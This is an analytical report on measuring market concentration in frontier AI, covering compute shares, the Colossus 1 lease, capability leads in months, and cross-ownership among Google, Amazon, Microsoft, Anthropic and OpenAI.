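Adjusting only the total for installation delays makes the delays look about twice as important as they are. The top four's share of the compute the five laboratories use barely changes, staying between 88% and 91% after the adjustment.

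Epoch AI published better estimates in September, which give the medians of 1.74 million for OpenAI and 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, along with 1.19 million for Anthropic, 996,000 for Meta's laboratory and 615,000 for SpaceXAI. The top four therefore have 34% of the world total of 16 million, and still 90% of what the five use. Epoch AI also assumes longer delays in the September model, with about 70% of Google's and Meta's chips running. If the same share of all chips is running, the world total falls to 14 million and the top four's share rises to 39%.

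A better total for judging frontier development would include every developer at or near the frontier. Epoch AI's figures leave out the Chinese laboratories, as well as Microsoft's and Amazon's internal efforts, about which it knows little. For CR4 to fall below 65%, the missing developers would need to use about 2.35 million H100-equivalents between them, as many as OpenAI and SpaceXAI combined. Chinese companies own only about 1 million in total. CR4 among frontier developers is therefore probably above 65%, and this conclusion does not depend on counting only five firms.

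No laboratory clearly passes 35%, but the estimates are too uncertain to rule it out. OpenAI has an estimated 28% of the compute that the five laboratories use. Epoch AI leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers, but it includes the equivalent chips for Anthropic, because Anthropic pays for them. Adding the Microsoft-run chips could increase OpenAI's compute by up to 25% and raise its share to as much as 33%. Google DeepMind would have 36% if its compute were at the top of its estimated range and the other laboratories' compute were at their medians.

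The Microsoft-run chips belong in a count of who serves OpenAI's models to customers, but not in a count of who can train the next model, because OpenAI probably cannot move them to research. OpenAI can move its own chips, which it divided about equally in 2025 between serving customers and R&D.

### The Colossus 1 lease

SpaceXAI owns the chips in Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to use all of the site's capacity, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates at 276,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI kept its larger Colossus 2 site for its own models, though Anthropic rents part of it too. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* attributes higher usage limits for customers to this and other recent deals, so at least some of the capacity went to serving models.

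The lease moved no chips and changed no owner's share, but it changed the shares of use considerably. Suppose that nothing else had changed since the end of 2025:

| | Before the lease | After the lease |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's share of the five laboratories' use | 19% | 24% |
| SpaceXAI's share | 10% | 6% |
| CR4 by use | 90% | 94% |
| HHI by use | 2,219 | 2,344 |
| Change in HHI by owner | | 0 |

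In reality, all five laboratories were adding chips in 2026, so the table shows only the effect of the lease, not current shares.

Measuring by revenue would give a third result. While SpaceXAI used Colossus 1 for its own models, the site was captive supply and earned no cloud revenue. Once Anthropic began paying for it, SpaceX became a large seller of rented compute without building anything new. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). SpaceX's stock-market filing, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), states that the price covers capacity at both Colossus sites. An analyst who measured cloud concentration by revenue would see a new competitor and might conclude that the market had become more open, even though the smallest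 of the five laboratories had become smaller when measured by use.

SpaceX's entry gave developers another company to rent compute from, but its lease to Anthropic left SpaceXAI with less compute for its own models. Either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic's extra share depends on SpaceX's willingness to keep renting to it. Anyone reporting a developer's share of compute use should therefore also state how much of it is rented and for how long.

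### Matching the total to the question

The measures differ because they divide by different totals. In this table, the figures for use come from Epoch AI's September estimates:

| Question | Total | Largest share | CR4 | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop the supply of new chips? | Output of one step, here advanced packaging | 90% | At least 90% | 8,100 |
| Who controls the chips already sold? | 20 million H100-equivalents | 25% | 66% | 1,240 to 1,400 |
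| How much of the world's running compute do the leading laboratories use? | 16 million | 11% | 34% | At least 325 |
| How evenly do the five laboratories share their compute? | 6.1 million | 28% | 90% | 2,219 |

For a developer looking to rent compute, the relevant total is the compute available to rent. At the end of 2025, Meta had no cloud business and Google kept about half of its AI compute for itself. If every other owner rented out everything, about 15 million H100-equivalents were for rent. Microsoft had 23% of that total, Google and Amazon had 16% each, and CR4 was at least 62%. These figures are rough because Microsoft and Amazon use some of their chips themselves. They suggest that no provider dominates, and that a developer refused by one could turn to another if it had free capacity.

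The world total is the most misleading of the four for frontier capability. Even if the top four laboratories use only 34% of running compute, much of the rest is unavailable to challengers because it is under long-term contract or belongs to Google and Meta, which use it for advertising, content recommendations and other products. Google and Meta could move some of it to their own laboratories. By Epoch AI's median estimates, Google could raise DeepMind's compute from 1.58 million to about 2.3 million without taking any from its cloud customers, and Meta could raise its laboratory's from 1 million to about 1.8 million, slightly more than OpenAI had. Shares of use therefore understate the potential of laboratories with rich parent companies, and analysts should read them alongside shares of ownership.

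H100-equivalents are also a better measure of capacity to train models than of capacity to serve customers. A chip's peak rate of calculation usually limits training, but memory speed often matters more when running a model for users. Two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents may therefore serve quite different numbers of users.

For owners, the 66% CR4 is a fair reason to ask whether the hyperscalers compete for tenants, but it is too close to 65% to be strong evidence on its own. For users, CR4 is a sound indication that a few developers hold most frontier compute, provided the analyst allows for the developers missing from the list. No owner or user triggers the 35% single-firm threshold, which is probably the right result on the 2025 data because several companies had enough compute to train a frontier model.

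That could change within a few years. Epoch AI considers a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the world total triples. Their combined share grows by a third each year:

$$20\% \times \left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^t$$

The share passes 35% after about two years and 60% after just under four. Epoch AI doubts that growth this fast can continue once the leading laboratories use most of the world's chips, because their compute could then grow only as fast as chip production. At that point, TSMC's and ASML's output would limit the laboratories directly, and shares at the top of the supply chain would matter more than shares among developers.

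## Judging concentration in training, where nothing is sold

Shares of compute indicate how much training each developer could do, but not who has trained the most capable models. No one can calculate the market shares of frontier training that would fill this gap, because trained models have no common unit for adding them into a total, as sales have dollars and chips have H100-equivalents. Analysts have used counts of models, training compute and test scores instead. Scores are most useful when an analyst converts them into months of lead, but months of lead can't be used to calculate CR4 or the HHI either.

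### Unreleased models

Developers do most training for their own use, and they never sell access to some of the models they train. In May 2026, Epoch AI listed a Google DeepMind system called AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased and had no score for it. Outsiders usually learn of such systems only if the developer announces them.

A developer can also sell a model to only a few customers. The OECD notes that Anthropic restricted its Mythos models to selected companies for cybersecurity reasons, and warns that this could give those companies an undue advantage. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began. In April 2026, most buyers therefore could not get one of the strongest models for cyber work, and its sales were probably a poor guide to its importance.

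Suppose four developers each have 25% of sales, and one of them, D, holds an unreleased model six months ahead of anything its rivals have. The lead then doubles to twelve months. Customers still buy the same products from the same sellers, so neither index moves:

| D's position | D's share of sales | CR4 | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months ahead, model unreleased | 25% | 100% | 2,500 |
| Twelve months ahead, model unreleased | 25% | 100% | 2,500 |
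| Twelve months ahead, D moves chips from customers to research | 10% | 100% | 2,800 |
| Twelve months ahead, D releases the model and wins half of each rival's sales | 62.5% | 100% | 4,375 |

If D moves chips from its customers to its own research, its share falls to 10%, which is within every safe harbour, even though it is still a year ahead. Its share passes 60% only after it releases the model and other people can use it.

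### Counts of models

Akimitsu counted 164 frontier models from 2025 in Epoch AI's data and found an HHI of about 490 across their developers, the same as if about 20 developers had each trained an equal share. The HHI is the sum of the developers' squared shares, so no developer can have trained more than about 22% of the models. By this measure, training looks far less concentrated than sales or compute.

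But a list of 164 models in one year must include many that were well behind the best, and a count gives them all equal weight. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159.4 and Alibaba's small Qwen 3.6 Flash, released in the same month, scores 145.2. The best available score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the two models are roughly a year apart. Counting models would still give a developer with ten weak ones a 6% share, ten times the 0.6% share of a developer with one outstanding model.

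A stricter definition shortens the list. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, but only 8 had a model on the price-quality frontier, where no other model offers higher quality for the same price. If all developers had equal shares, the HHI would be 213 for the 47 and 1,250 for the 8. Even 8 is probably too many for judging who leads, because a cheap and fairly weak model can be the best at its price.

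Grouping the models by country gives a very different result. Akimitsu's country-level index rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, but the 2026 figure covers only 23 models through July. If each model belongs to one country, only one split of 23 models produces that index, with 16 from one country, 6 from another and 1 from a third:

$$10{,}000 \times \frac{16^2 + 6^2 + 1^2}{23^2} \approx 5{,}539$$

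Moving one model from the leading country to the second would lower the index to 5,198. In 2025, the last full year, developers in China released 79 models and developers in the United States released 68, which puts the index between 4,040 and 4,150. The index has probably risen since, but 23 models are too few to estimate by how much.

The country-level index is so much higher mainly because it treats all of a country's developers as one. That makes sense for judging whether a government could restrict access to frontier models, but not for judging whether OpenAI and Google compete. Counts also disagree on which country leads. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index counted 50 US models and 30 Chinese ones, while Akimitsu counted more Chinese models than US ones. The two lists probably have different standards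 for which models are important enough to include.

### Training compute

The number of calculations used to train a model has a common unit, so it could in principle be used to calculate shares. But developers of closed models have mostly stopped publishing the information needed to do this. Vipra and Korinek noted in 2023 that OpenAI had withheld GPT-4's size and architecture, citing competition and safety, and that Google had done the same for PaLM 2. Epoch AI's table from May 2026 gives no training compute for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. It includes estimates for some older closed models, but labels those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. Training compute is easier to estimate for open-weight models because their size is public.

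Accurate figures could still mislead:

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (operations) | Share of the three | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 87% | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 12% | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 1% | 148.2 |

By training compute, xAI would have 87% of this small group, above the 70% to 80% that US courts usually require for monopoly power. Yet xAI's Grok 4 has the lowest score of the three models, although the scores are too close to be sure of the order. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, came out six months after Grok 4 and reached a similar score with about one eighty-sixth of the compute, so better methods can make up for a great deal of compute.

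Estimates of training compute also usually cover only the final run. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024, a revision of their 2023 paper) points out that developers also use compute on trial runs to find a design that works. A developer could do years of expensive research and still have a small share of estimated training compute until its next model appears.

### Scores and months of lead

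Test scores come closer to what matters, because they measure what a model can do. This table compares leading models from seven developers, using Epoch AI's scores from May 2026. The last column converts each gap into time at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year:

| Developer | Model | ECI | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
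| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max | 150.2 | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 9.4 | 8.1 |

OpenAI's public lead over its nearest rival was two or three months, and the four US developers were within four months of one another. Most of these scores have uncertainty ranges more than ten points wide, so the order among the top four is unreliable.

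The scores cannot be turned into market shares, because the scale has no natural zero and the shares depend on where an analyst starts counting. OpenAI has 20% of the total of the five highest scores. If an analyst counts only the points above GPT-5's 150, OpenAI's share is 32%, and if the count starts from 151, it is 35%.

Head-to-head ratings can at least produce shares without an arbitrary zero. The LMSYS leaderboard asks people which of two models gave the better answer, and a difference of $\Delta$ points between models A and B implies that A wins with probability

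$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

In November 2024, OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 rating points, which Korinek and Vipra converted to a 55.3% chance of winning a head-to-head comparison. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same formula amounts to giving each model some lottery tickets and drawing a winner. Among the top four models that month, OpenAI's would have held 30% of the tickets, and the HHI would have been about 2,540. But adding a fifth model would reduce every other model's share. The shares also measure what users prefer in ordinary requests, such as asking for a holiday itinerary, where users may see no difference between models that are far apart in advanced research.

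Measuring a lead in months avoids some of these problems, and several organisations have estimated leads this way. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists comparisons between open-weight and closed models. UK AISI has tested open-weight models on cyber tasks, and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has tested Chinese models on a wider range of tasks.

| Who is behind whom | Date | Test | Gap in months |
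|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed | October 2025 | ECI | About 3 |
| Open-weight behind closed | May 2026 | ECI | 4 |
| Open-weight behind closed | Mid-2026 | UK AISI's cyber tasks | 4 to 7 |
| Open-weight behind closed | September 2026 | Epoch AI's test of visual reasoning | About 7 |
| Open-weight behind closed | October 2026 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 |
| Chinese behind US | Since 2023 | ECI, from Epoch AI | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
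| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the frontier | April 2026 | CAISI's tests | About 8 |

The larger gaps late in 2026 come from narrower tests, so they do not show that open-weight models have fallen further behind. UK AISI found that the gap on cyber tasks had been 6 to 10 months for earlier models and had since narrowed. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, for reasons including US export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

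Some sources describe the same gap as nearly closed. Stanford's AI Index put the leading US model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 and called the gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of about 3% in October. A percentage difference in scores is a poor measure of a lead, for the same reason that a share of scores is. On the ECI, Kimi K2.6 is only 5% below GPT-5.5 Pro, but the best available score took more than six months to rise that far, so a 3% gap and a seven-month gap can both be correct.

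The length of a lead also depends on how an analyst calculates it. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, sets out three methods, which give quite different answers for Kimi K2.6. It appeared on April 20, 2026 with a score between those of GPT-5, from August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025:

- Counting from GPT-5, which Kimi K2.6 had passed, gives 8.4 months and overstates the gap.
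- Counting from Gemini 3 Pro, which it had not reached, gives 5 months and understates the gap.
- Drawing a straight line between the two closed models gives about 7 months.

The blogger prefers a smooth line, which is probably the best choice because developers release models in jumps. The method matters for Epoch AI's figures on open-weight models. Epoch AI reports an average gap of 4 months, or 8 points, but at 14 points a year, gaining 8 points takes about 7 months. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain that many between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

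The choice of test makes a similar difference. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so private tests are probably better evidence.

All these gaps compare released models. The real gap also depends on how long each developer keeps a finished model to itself:

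$$\text{real lead} = \text{public lead} + \text{leader's delay} - \text{follower's delay}$$

If the leader waits four months before releasing a model and the follower waits one, a public lead of four months is an actual lead of seven. Nobody outside the developers knows these delays, so a public estimate of three or four months is weak evidence that the leader is only that far ahead.

A lead can also be measured in money. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes comparing models by how much money each needs to reach a fixed score (METR, 2026). This works well for tasks that several models can do. It gives no number for a model that can't reach the score at any price, so it can't measure the lead when only one developer has a capability.

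### Whether a lead shrinks or grows

Even a perfectly measured lead may look smaller every year by one metric and larger by another. Fogelson and colleagues compare a frontier developer, whose spending on training grows exponentially, with a developer on a fixed budget. Better chips and methods help both, so the compute each can effectively use grows, but the frontier developer's grows faster. Let $C_0$ be the effective compute both start with, and let it grow by a factor of $b$ a year for the frontier developer and a smaller factor $a$ for the other. If $P$ is the performance that a given amount of compute produces, the gap after $t$ years is

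$$P(b^t C_0) - P(a^t C_0)$$

They call a metric "meek" if this gap eventually shrinks to zero and "mighty" if it does not. Any metric with a ceiling is meek, as long as more compute never makes performance worse. On a test with a maximum score of 100%, for example, the leader runs out of room to improve and the other developer catches up. A metric without a ceiling is meek only if it grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

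The same models can be converging on one metric and diverging on another. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and a model fails at each step with probability $\epsilon$. The longest task that it completes with probability $q$ has about

$$n \approx \frac{-\ln q}{\epsilon}$$

steps. Halving the error rate doubles the length. Now suppose that two developers start with an error rate of 8%. Each year the leader cuts its rate to a quarter and the follower cuts its rate in half:

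| Year | Leader's error | Follower's error | Gap in accuracy | Leader's task length at 50% success | Follower's task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 8% | 0 points | 8 steps | 8 steps |
| 1 | 2% | 4% | 2 points | 34 steps | 17 steps |
| 2 | 0.5% | 2% | 1.5 points | 138 steps | 34 steps |
| 3 | 0.125% | 1% | 0.9 points | 554 steps | 69 steps |

By the third year, both models are about 99% accurate or better, so an engineer who checks every step sees little difference in accuracy. But one model can handle tasks eight times as long as the other, which matters to an engineer who wants to leave a model working alone. Both engineers are right about what they need. Fogelson and colleagues use a similar pair of engineers.

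The right metric therefore depends on what someone could do with the capability. If the concern is whether a model can help a user reproduce a known software vulnerability, a fixed level of capability may be enough. Developers with small budgets will eventually reach that level, so a leader's control over the capability is temporary. If each further improvement is valuable, as it may be for long research projects, the leader can stay ahead for as long as it keeps outspending the rest. Where only first place counts, as with a government contract for the best model, a leader can win every contest with even a tiny advantage.

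The mathematics is sound, but it describes the long run. In the table, the accuracy gap grows in the first year before shrinking, and Fogelson and colleagues warn that convergence could take a long time. By one common estimate of how performance improves with scale, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. Fogelson and colleagues also assume that improvements in chips and methods reach everyone. If leaders keep their best methods secret, followers will catch up more slowly. A regulator can therefore learn little from convergence on a capped test about who will have an exclusive capability in the next two years.

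### The natural monopoly argument

The argument that one firm will end up with the best model starts from the large one-time cost of training. Suppose two developers each spend $1 billion on research and $1 billion on serving customers, an even split like OpenAI's in 2025. Together they spend $4 billion. If one of them served everyone with one model, the total would be $3 billion, a saving of 25%. With four such developers, the saving would be 37.5%.

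Vipra and Korinek added other reasons in 2023. One model can serve many industries, users' conversations provide data for improving it, and the first developers secure scarce chips and staff. Secrecy also makes the leader harder to copy. They concluded that the market tends towards natural monopoly, but could still have a small number of producers.

Fourteen months later, Korinek and Vipra described the market as a "stark contrast" to the one in their first draft. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead when they wrote that draft, but by November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that outscored the original version. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra still expected economies of scale to push the market towards concentration, but no longer described a single clear leader.

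The 16 laboratories that matched the original GPT-4 are weaker evidence than they seem, because the model was 20 months old by then. They showed that many developers could reach an old frontier, where Vipra and Korinek had predicted strong competition. xAI's rise is a better test because the company started from nothing and reached the current frontier. Its owner could pay for a great deal of compute, so its rise shows that a very rich entrant can succeed.

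Evidence from 2026 fits a market with a few leaders and many followers. The OECD found that developers stay on the price-quality frontier for only a few months. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier leaders in the United States and a changing group of dozens of strong developers in China. Leadership among open-weight models changes quickly. When Z.ai's GLM-5.2 appeared in June, CAISI rated it as probably the best open-weight model on cyber tasks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has since outscored it in CAISI's tests, and in October Epoch AI ranked Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 first on its own cyber index.

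No developer has held the frontier alone since 2023, so the prediction of a single leader has failed so far, though the prediction of few leaders has held up. Korinek and Vipra reported that spending on compute for frontier training had grown about threefold a year. At that rate, a frontier run would cost about $3.8 billion in 2026, up from an estimated $130 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. The actual cost appears to be in the hundreds of millions, which may help explain why several developers can still afford one.

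That could change if leaders stopped releasing their best models. Rivals could no longer study each new model and train on its answers, as they have been able to do. An unreleased model could also help to build its successor. Vipra and Korinek expected that models able to improve themselves would give lasting advantages to incumbents that invested heavily. If D's own model made its research 25% faster than its rivals', D would do in a year what would take them fifteen months, and its lead would grow by three months. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, consider such a feedback loop plausible but note that a shortage of compute could slow it. The catching-up of 2023 to 2026 is therefore only moderate evidence about what would happen if developers kept their best models to themselves.

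### What developers would have to disclose

A regulator could measure this layer fairly well with four pieces of information from each developer, updated at least every quarter:

1. The best score of any model it holds, released or not, on a common set of private tests, and the date when a model first reached that score.
2. The compute it used for research and training, for serving customers, and for running finished models internally.
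3. Who may use each unreleased or restricted model.
4. How its research spending divides between compute and staff, since a growing share for compute may mean that AI is doing more of the research.

The scores and dates would give the real lead in months, including the time before release. The compute figures would supply the missing total. If four developers used 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of all frontier research compute, the HHI would be 3,000 and the largest share would exceed a 35% threshold. Compute is still only an input, so a developer with better methods could lead in capability with less of it.

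Chan and colleagues propose tracking how each company allocates its compute and how it splits research spending between capital and labour. They want to track the automation of AI research, but the same data would also help measure concentration. They suggest that companies report the figures confidentially to governments, possibly as industry totals, because the figures are commercially sensitive. An industry total alone would not reveal concentration, so the regulator would need each company's figure even if it published only the HHI.

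Publishing an exact HHI could reveal more than the regulator intends. With three developers, each could use the index and its own share to work out the other two shares, though not which rival has which. It would be safer to publish a range or to state that some developer has passed a given threshold.

Developers would also have a reason to understate an unreleased model's capability, for instance by testing it with too little computing time. The regulator should therefore run the tests itself. UK AISI's work on Mythos Preview shows that a public body can test a model that most customers cannot buy.

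## Counting firms that own, fund or supply one another

CR4 and the HHI treat every firm on a list as independent. Yet Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Google also rents chips to Anthropic, resells its models and sells Gemini in competition with them. The result can depend on whether an analyst counts Google and Anthropic as one firm or two. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind used 26% of the five leading US laboratories' compute and Anthropic used 19%, and the HHI was 2,219. Counted as one firm, they would have 45%, well above a 35% threshold, and the HHI would be about 3,220.

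### Investors that are also suppliers and competitors

Anthropic's final prospectus, from its stock-market listing in November 2026, gives the clearest account of these ties. Lichtenberg reports the main terms:

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's stock | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Votes | None | None |
| Money invested | About $18 billion | About $33 billion |
| Anthropic's minimum spending with the investor | $110 billion, to April 2036 | $121.3 billion, to July 2033 |
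| Competing models | Nova | Gemini |

Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through a single special share. Amazon's and Google's stakes could still change. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) explains that the non-voting shares become voting shares when sold, so Amazon cannot vote its stake but can sell it to a buyer who can. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted them all into shares. It can convert them only while it owns 12% or less, unless it waives that limit.

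Anthropic also has to pay the two companies at least $231 billion for computing capacity, whether or not it uses it. That is more than four times what they have invested, and about 29% of Anthropic's total compute commitments, which Mowshowitz (2026) puts at roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Between January and September 2026, Anthropic earned 44% of its revenue through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023, according to Lichtenberg. The cloud companies keep a fee on those sales.

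Other suppliers have become investors or lenders. Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC joined Google in buying $26 billion of Anthropic's non-voting stock at the listing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom's notes pay Anthropic's chip rent, and that the interest compounds instead of falling due in cash. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets.

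After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft announced that it held about 27% of the new company, though later funding rounds have probably diluted this. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the company's directors. Press reports from April 2026, collected in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, described the two companies' relationship as no longer exclusive, with Microsoft keeping access to OpenAI's technology until 2032.

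The relationship between Microsoft and OpenAI still matters a great deal to both. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 30, 2026, or about 11% of Microsoft's total. Microsoft would put that revenue at risk if it withheld compute from OpenAI. Microsoft also sells Claude and owns Anthropic stock, so it has an interest in two competing developers as well as in its own models.

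### What the US and UK authorities found

The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covers three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each with Anthropic. The agency ordered the five companies to hand over information, and its staff studied what they submitted up to September 2024. They found several kinds of terms, though not every term appeared in every partnership:

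- The cloud companies received equity and rights to a share of revenue.
- Some gained consultation rights, exclusivity or advance notice of important decisions.
- The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud services, which the FTC calls circular spending.
- The partners shared technical and financial information, and some could place engineers in each other's companies.

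Staff identified three possible effects to watch. Cloud companies might limit other developers' access to compute, developers might find it harder to switch cloud providers, and cloud companies might use confidential information to build competing products. The study did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

Commissioner Andrew Ferguson voted to publish the facts but objected to the part about future effects as speculation. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, he argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions. He was right about the study's limits, but Anthropic's prospectus has since given some support to all three concerns. In it, Anthropic warns that cloud companies may put their own compute needs first and learn things that help their competing products,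 and discloses spending commitments that make leaving expensive. Companies list many risks that never happen, so the prospectus is evidence only that the investors could do these things.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at similar deals under merger law. In April 2024 it described a web of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It then decided five cases:

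| Deal | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No merger, because Microsoft had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | A merger, but no realistic prospect of substantial harm to competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Outside the CMA's powers, because UK sales and shares were too low |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No merger, because Google had not gained material influence |
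| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | No merger, because Microsoft's influence had not become control |

The CMA never decided whether Amazon's partnership with Anthropic harmed competition, because Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million and the two companies did not together supply 25% of any relevant product or service. Anthropic's revenue has grown so fast since then that it would probably exceed the turnover threshold today.

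In the Microsoft case, the CMA found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. UK law has three levels of control: material influence over a company's policy, control in practice, and a controlling interest. A move from one level to the next counts as a new merger, and the CMA concluded that Microsoft had not made such a move. The decision therefore does not show that OpenAI is independent of Microsoft.

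### When the law treats two companies as one

Other legal tests require more than material influence. The US Supreme Court held in *Copperweld* (1984) that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary are a single enterprise, so they cannot conspire with each other. EU law treats two companies as one if one exercises decisive influence over the other, and presumes such influence when a parent owns all or nearly all of a subsidiary. Under Canada's Competition Act, one corporation generally controls another if it holds more than half of the votes.

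By these tests, Anthropic is separate from Amazon and Google, and OpenAI is probably separate from Microsoft, so an analyst should list each company separately in the main calculation. But legally separate companies can still compete less hard because one profits from the other. The 2023 US merger guidelines give three reasons why a minority stake may harm competition: the investor may influence the other firm, have less reason to compete with it, or see its confidential information.

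### An HHI that counts partial ownership

The economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop published a way to measure the second of these effects in 2000. Suppose firm A buys a silent 14% stake in its competitor B, so it receives 14% of B's profits but has no say in how B operates. If A then wins a customer from B who is worth $100 in profit to either firm, A gains only $86 overall, because its part of B's profits falls by $14. A therefore has a little less reason to cut its price.

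In the Cournot model, a firm's margin is proportional to its market share. With a silent stake of $\beta$, A sets its output as if its share were $s_A + \beta s_B$. Multiplying by A's share, as the HHI does, gives one extra term:

$$\text{modified HHI} = \text{HHI} + \beta s_A s_B$$

The stake adds

$$0.14 \times 20 \times 30 = 84$$

If five other firms have 10% each, the ordinary HHI is 1,800 and the modified HHI is 1,884. The 84-point difference is less than the 100-point rise that the US and Canadian merger presumptions require, though authorities set that figure for the ordinary HHI. A stake of about 17% would raise the difference above 100 points.

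Control adds much more. If A also decides how much B sells, it has a reason to hold B back. When B raises its price and some of its customers move to A, A keeps all of the profit it gains from them but bears only 14% of what B loses. A therefore values a dollar of its own profit as much as $1/0.14$, or about $7, of B's. The addition becomes

$$\left(\beta + \frac{1}{\beta}\right)s_A s_B = (0.14 + 7.14) \times 600 \approx 4{,}370$$

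| What A's 14% stake brings | Points added to the HHI |
|---|---|
| Profits only | 84 |
| Profits, and influence in proportion to the stake | 195 |
| For comparison, a full merger of A and B | 1,200 |
| Profits, and complete control of B | 4,370 |

The second row assumes that one investor with no other interest in the market owns the remaining 86% of B. Complete control scores worse than a full merger because a merged firm would bear all of B's losses. The last figure is an extreme case, since B's other shareholders would normally object or sue. If company law forced A to run B purely in B's interest, the addition would fall back to 84.

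Economists disagree about how well the modified index predicts prices. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu (2018) found that US air fares were 3% to 7% higher because the same investment funds owned competing airlines. Other researchers used different methods to study airlines and found little or no effect. The index is therefore more useful for showing whether a stake could matter than for predicting how much prices will rise.

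Google's stake in Anthropic does little to the count at the start of this section. Using shares of the five laboratories' compute as a stand-in for market shares, it adds

$$0.134 \times 25.8 \times 19.4 \approx 67$$

which raises the HHI from 2,219 to 2,286. If Google had control, even the full-merger figure of 3,220 could be too low. Votes and veto rights therefore matter much more to this calculation than the difference between a 13% and a 15% stake.

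Amazon's stake in Anthropic barely changes the modified index. If Amazon's own models had 2% of a market and Anthropic had 20%, Amazon's 14.6% stake would add 6 points. Amazon also supplies compute that Anthropic would struggle to replace quickly, but the formula has no term for supply.

Fees can soften competition in the same way as an ownership stake. Suppose Google earns $100 in profit when a customer chooses Gemini, and $20 in fees when the customer buys Claude through Google's cloud. Losing the customer to Claude then costs Google only $80, before counting its stake in Anthropic or the rent on the chips. An analyst who looked only at stock ownership would miss the effect of the fees, which is larger than that of the stake.

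### Mapping the ties between companies

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, published in November 2026, records supply and funding ties as well as ownership. The researchers started with 36 model developers and searched Google for news of each one's deals, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents. Removing duplicates and rarely mentioned names left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. The researchers checked 50 of the extracted relationships by hand and confirmed 45. They could no longer check the sources for four of the others, and the fifth was an established relationship wrongly labelled as proposed.

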